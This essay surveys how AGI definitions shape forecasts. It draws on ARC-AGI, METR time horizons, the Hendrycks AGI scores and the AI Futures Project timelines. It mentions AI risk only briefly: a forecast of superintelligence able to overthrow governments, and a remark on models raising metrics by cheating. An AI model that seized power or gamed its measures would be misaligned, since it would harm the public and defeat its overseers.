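| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | No |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | No |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | Sometimes, and slowly |
| Turn any written proof into a form a computer can check | Mostly |

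Marcus knew of no successes in September, but the last task now looks close to being achieved. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof of about 15,000 pages. The task also requires a faithful translation, and Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it matches the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof.

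ARC-AGI-3 scores count toward the video-game task, but those games are tiny compared with most commercial ones. The 3-SAT algorithm is a candidate for the discovery task, if the judges accept computer science. The book and screenplay tasks are probably the hardest to satisfy, because whether a work is "worthy of a prize" is a matter of taste. If AI fails at both, Brundage needs it to succeed at all of the other eight.

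### Have the critics moved the target?

Each time AI has beaten an ARC test, ARC Prize has made a harder one and said that AGI still has not arrived. This looks to many people like moving the goalposts.

The organisers reply that they always meant to do this. ARC Prize quotes Chollet's December 2024 statement that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. That is a fixed target, and each version of the test is one attempt to show that AI hasn't reached it. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, similarly called it a falsifiable claim that AGI doesn't exist as long as people can solve these problems and AI can't. In the same article, Lukas Donkers, a game developer on ARC-AGI-3, said beforehand that a high score on the test would not mean AGI.

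This position is consistent. Failing an entrance exam can likewise rule a candidate out, even though passing isn't enough to get in. ARC could therefore show only that AI had not yet succeeded. People who read a high score as proof of AGI expected more from the test than its designers had claimed for it.

The charge is stronger against the explanations that came with the tests. Donkers expected that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would master ARC-AGI-3. He thought such a system probably wouldn't owe its success to the Transformer and might not even learn by backpropagation, the technique that makes gradient descent practical in large networks. He also said that no big lab would master the test by throwing money and computation at it. He called this his personal view. Within months the big labs mastered it with successors to the models that had failed. A critic can fairly move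 on to a new test after that, but should be less confident in explaining the next low score.

ARC-AGI-4 could be the first version to change what the series measures. Chollet's criterion is that regular people find the tasks easy, and most people never invent anything of note. The new test will still meet that criterion if it asks for small inventions that an ordinary person could manage in an afternoon. If only an exceptional person could pass it, a low score will no longer show that models lack something that people in general have.

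## How forecasts change with the capabilities counted

Forecasts for AGI run from 2027 to the 2040s and beyond, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they count different capabilities as AGI. You also can't tell from a date which methods the forecaster has in mind. Many forecasters allow for inventions that nobody has made yet, so a person can expect AGI within a few years and still believe that today's methods have a ceiling, even with reasoning training and a good harness.

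### What each definition requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" means a system could qualify even if it did some jobs very badly. Read literally, the definition also includes physical labour, so AI would have to do a lot of that too. Many people limit the definition to work done at a computer without saying so, which makes their forecasts for AGI earlier.

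Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a scale instead. On his scale, as described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Even a model that proves famous theorems would not count as a minimal AGI if it couldn't do something that nearly everyone can.

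Demis Hassabis's definition is closer to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Chollet instead defines AGI as learning as efficiently as people do, which concerns how a system gains abilities rather than which ones it has.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word and forecasts narrower milestones:

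- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The coding and research milestones depend on what a company would choose, so a missing ability matters only if it would change that choice. For example, an AI could count as an Automated Coder even if it couldn't follow a film.

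### A survey in which wording moved the date by decades

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

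Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap well unless the respondents misread the question. Perhaps they thought of a task as something short and well defined, and of an occupation as years of judgement and responsibility. The survey also asked them to consider several specific jobs, including one they expected machines to master last, before they answered the question about all occupations.

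In the previous year's survey, the forecasts for the same questions were 2060 and 2164. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the forecasts moved earlier by 13 and 48 years. Those shifts are large, but smaller than the 69-year gap between the forecasts for the two wordings. The researchers answered the later survey before the first reasoning models existed, so neither of its dates is a good guide to what experts think now.

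### Three abilities by 2030

People who agree about the facts can still make very different forecasts, depending on which capabilities they count. As an invented example, suppose that by 2030 AI has a 90% chance of matching the best mathematicians, a 60% chance of operating any office software reliably, and a 30% chance of learning a job over several months as a good employee does.

```
All three, if independent             0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3        = 16%
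All three, if they rise together      the smallest chance    = 30%
At least one, if they rise together   the largest chance     = 90%
At least one, if independent          1 - 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7    = 97%
```

"Rise together" means that whenever AI has a harder ability, it also has the easier ones, so the chance that it has all three equals the chance that it has the hardest. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it has all three is the product of the three separate chances.

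Two people could therefore agree on all three chances and still give answers of 16% and 97%, because the first requires all three abilities and the second requires at least one. Even if both required all three, their answers could differ by almost a factor of two. Someone who thinks that one general ability to learn underlies the others will be nearer to 30%, and someone who thinks that each ability needs a separate breakthrough will be nearer to 16%. This is much the same disagreement as the one about whether reasoning training generalises.

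Under the demanding definition, progress on the hardest ability raises the forecast most. If the three abilities are independent, raising the chance for mathematics from 90% to 100% raises the chance of all three only from 16% to 18%, while raising the chance for learning a job from 30% to 60% doubles it to 32%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis should therefore barely change this forecast, unless it is also evidence about the other abilities.

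### How an average hides a missing ability

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrowed a theory of human intelligence from psychology, divided cognition into ten abilities, and gave each one up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
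| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. A forecaster who extended the trend in the total might predict 100% within a few years, even though the memory score has not improved. A model could score full marks on everything else, reach 90%, and still be unable to remember anything from one week to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have scored zero.

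Weighting the capabilities equally is also a choice, and it makes mathematics count as much as speed. GPT-5 had already reached the top mark for mathematics, so the later proofs can't raise its successors' scores. Both models are now old, and GPT-5's successors would probably do better on vision and working memory.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

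#### When a missing ability can be worked around

A missing ability doesn't always matter, because something else may make up for it. A model that can't hear can read a transcript, and one that can't store memories can keep a long record in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call the second workaround a "capability contortion" because it hides the weakness without removing it.

Workarounds work well when a job needs the missing ability only occasionally. Suppose an AI does a 40-hour job almost instantly but needs an hour of a person's judgement. One person can finish about 40 such jobs in the time that one used to take. If half the work needs that person's judgement, they can finish at most two, however fast the AI is. This is one reason a model can be extremely useful to a mathematician, who picks a problem and waits for a proof, but much less useful to a manager who makes small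 judgements all day.

Whether a workaround counts depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability separately, so a workaround should get no credit. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI only has to do the tasks well, by any means. Under OpenAI's charter, software workarounds would count, but help from a person might not, because the system has to be "highly autonomous".

### Time horizons

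The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates this time to a model's success rate. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it may finish them in ten minutes.

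| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's report on the model, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The two Claude figures come from Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last figure is less exact, and Faisal (2026) relays it from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The four models are all reasoning models, and METR runs them as agents inside a harness.

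The growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Faisal, it was about 110 days by November 2026.

But the horizons of the best models are hard to measure, because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the current doubling time, it would take 13 months for horizons to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, which add much longer tasks and so aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

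#### Stricter success rates

A model that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can check its work cheaply, but not if a failure is expensive. GPT-5's horizon falls from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR's curve has roughly this form:

```
odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^k
```

For GPT-5, the two horizons imply that k is about 0.81. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, for which the formula gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. This extends the curve well beyond the range where METR can measure it reliably, and a few flawed tasks could distort the result. Still, the formula shows roughly how much a forecast depends on the success rate it requires. If k stays the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI will do a given task 80% of the time about 9 months after it can do it half the time, and 99% of the time about 29 months after that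 same starting point.

#### Differences between fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics contests and science questions were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Models have since become much better at using computers, so the gap may have narrowed.

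Judgement is harder to measure on this scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, though many human proposals would presumably fail that standard too. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A forecaster who extends the software trend to "all cognitive work" assumes that abilities like these will follow the same curve.

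Horizons are also shorter for ordinary work inside AI companies than on the benchmark trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own use of AI with METR horizons estimated from the Epoch index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the estimation method, since METR didn't measure those horizons directly.

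A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work were growing as fast as the benchmark trend, they would be only about 18 months behind. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. If that continues, horizons in real work will fall further behind the benchmarks, which matters more for long-range forecasts than the size of the gap today.

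### Current forecasts and what they date

In 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On 25 November 2026, he raised this to a provisional 65% before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He also interviewed Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board, in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

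| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
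| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so their figures don't allow for new laws or a pause.

Different definitions can make forecasters seem to disagree when they don't, but they can also hide a real disagreement. Legg's 65% is for AI that can do what most people can do by 2028. The upper end of the AI Futures Project's range for the same deadline is similar, but its forecast is for AI that matches the top experts in virtually everything. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his chance for the harder milestone by 2028 must be far below 65%, unless he has since shortened that interval. Legg and Hassabis each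 expect "AGI" in about two years, but they define it differently. On Legg's earlier schedule, something like Hassabis's version would arrive in the early 2030s.

In his two forecasts, Erdil gives very different dates for different milestones. He puts a 20% chance on AI beating every expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots will be able to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Charlie O'Neill's forecasts for office jobs and for expert work are similarly far apart.

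A precise definition can also make a bold prediction look much less likely. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this prediction in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance.

Recent mistakes have mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Cotra also underestimated progress. In January she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours, about a work week.

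This is a good reason to take early dates seriously for the kinds of progress that benchmarks measured, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that had no benchmark.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have kept fuller records of their forecasts than most forecasters. The table gives their medians for AGI, the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, though some early entries are their own later interpretations of looser statements.

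| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The entries up to January are from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April entries apply the shift of about a year and a half described in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either had expected.

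News reports have often misreported these forecasts. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. Kokotajlo's own record puts his median at 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and at December 2030 in January, and he had moved it earlier again in April. The AI Futures Project attributes similar errors to reporters mistaking results based on Lifland's assumptions, which its website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's, and to reporters comparing the most likely year in one forecast with the median in another.

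That second mistake can shift a date by years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, then 12%, 10%, 8% and 6% in the following years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2031. A reporter who sees 2027 quoted first and 2031 later may announce a four-year delay, although the forecast hasn't changed.

#### From time horizons to speed-ups

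The group has also changed the measure it uses to forecast the Automated Coder. It used to extend METR's time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, says that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

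The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

The forecast date is sensitive to the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. An experiment by METR found an uplift as low as 1.04, which would delay the date to 2030. METR thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

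In November the group made its largest recent forecast change, in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that the pace of progress had doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

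They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI gave late 2027. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates for the same milestone differ by well over a year, so a shared definition wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. All the methods are also uncertain because METR thinks the true pace could reasonably be anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

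The group's older scenario, *AI 2027*, provides a rough check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But they now think the world is five months ahead of the scenario on speed-up from AI. Whether the scenario looks too fast or too slow therefore depends on which of its predictions one checks.

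### Would faster AI research bring the slow abilities forward?

The earliest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement. If automated researchers solve continual learning, judgement and the other missing abilities, it hardly matters how slowly those abilities are improving today. Forecasters could then treat the abilities as rising together, since the ability to do AI research would produce the others.

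Patel makes this case despite his complaints about continual learning. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. It is still better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and he expects automated research to make that much progress in a single year. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many checkable measures of success, and that its discoveries tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for generating text and images.

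Cindy Wu objected that choosing the measure is most of the work, because researchers have to turn a vague idea into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel suggested several measures, including a model's loss on unseen text and how quickly it masters a video game it has never played. These are reasonable measures of learning, and the second is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. They don't measure judgement on long projects, whose results may take months to appear.

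Patel also addressed the worry that progress depends on data from experts in other fields. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared pretraining data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without knowing much about medicine or law. An automated researcher could presumably do the same. But the study was about pretraining, and it isn't clear that filtering text would teach a model to handle a difficult client.

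Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that the feedback from automated research would be strong enough for this, because better AI researchers would still have limited chips and real-world data. He gives a runaway process based on software alone a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years.

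The futurist Ramez Naam tried to measure the feedback. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, concludes that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model, each improvement leads to a further one that is g times as large, and the total is

```
1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + ... = 1 / (1 - g)     when g is below 1
```

If the feedback sustains itself at g = 1 and is now 5 to 10 times weaker, g is between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement is then only 11% to 25% larger than it would be without feedback. If g were 0.9, each improvement would be ten times as large as without feedback. A modest error in g therefore changes the result far more when g is near 1 than when it is low.

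Naam wrote in September, before METR reported the faster pace at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against Naam, but the forecasts for 2027 require the pace to keep rising. If it stayed at 1.7 times the old pace, an ability that had been ten years away would still take about six years to arrive.

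AI also may not yet be able to do the part of research that matters most here. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR are further evidence for this doubt, since thinking of a good experiment is part of a researcher's job. Lambert thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the work on network designs and data selection for the current class of models. That would make today's kind of model better and cheaper but might not supply what it lacks.

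Some abilities may also depend on experience that research can't speed up. Suppose one is ten years away at the present pace, with six years for research and four for collecting experience from robots, patients or court cases. If AI makes research five times faster, the wait falls to 6/5 + 4, or 5.2 years. If it makes research 50 times faster, the wait is still just over four years. Kokotajlo would reply that better learning methods would need less experience, which would shorten those four years too. That is plausible for learning new software, which an AI can practise quickly, but less so for judging decisions whose consequences take a year to appear.

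METR's next few updates should provide some evidence on whether automated research is speeding up progress on the slowly improving abilities, such as judgement. If it is, models' judgement scores should start to catch up as AI research gets faster. If research gets faster and those scores hardly change, forecasters who require every ability should move their dates later, even if models make spectacular progress in mathematics.
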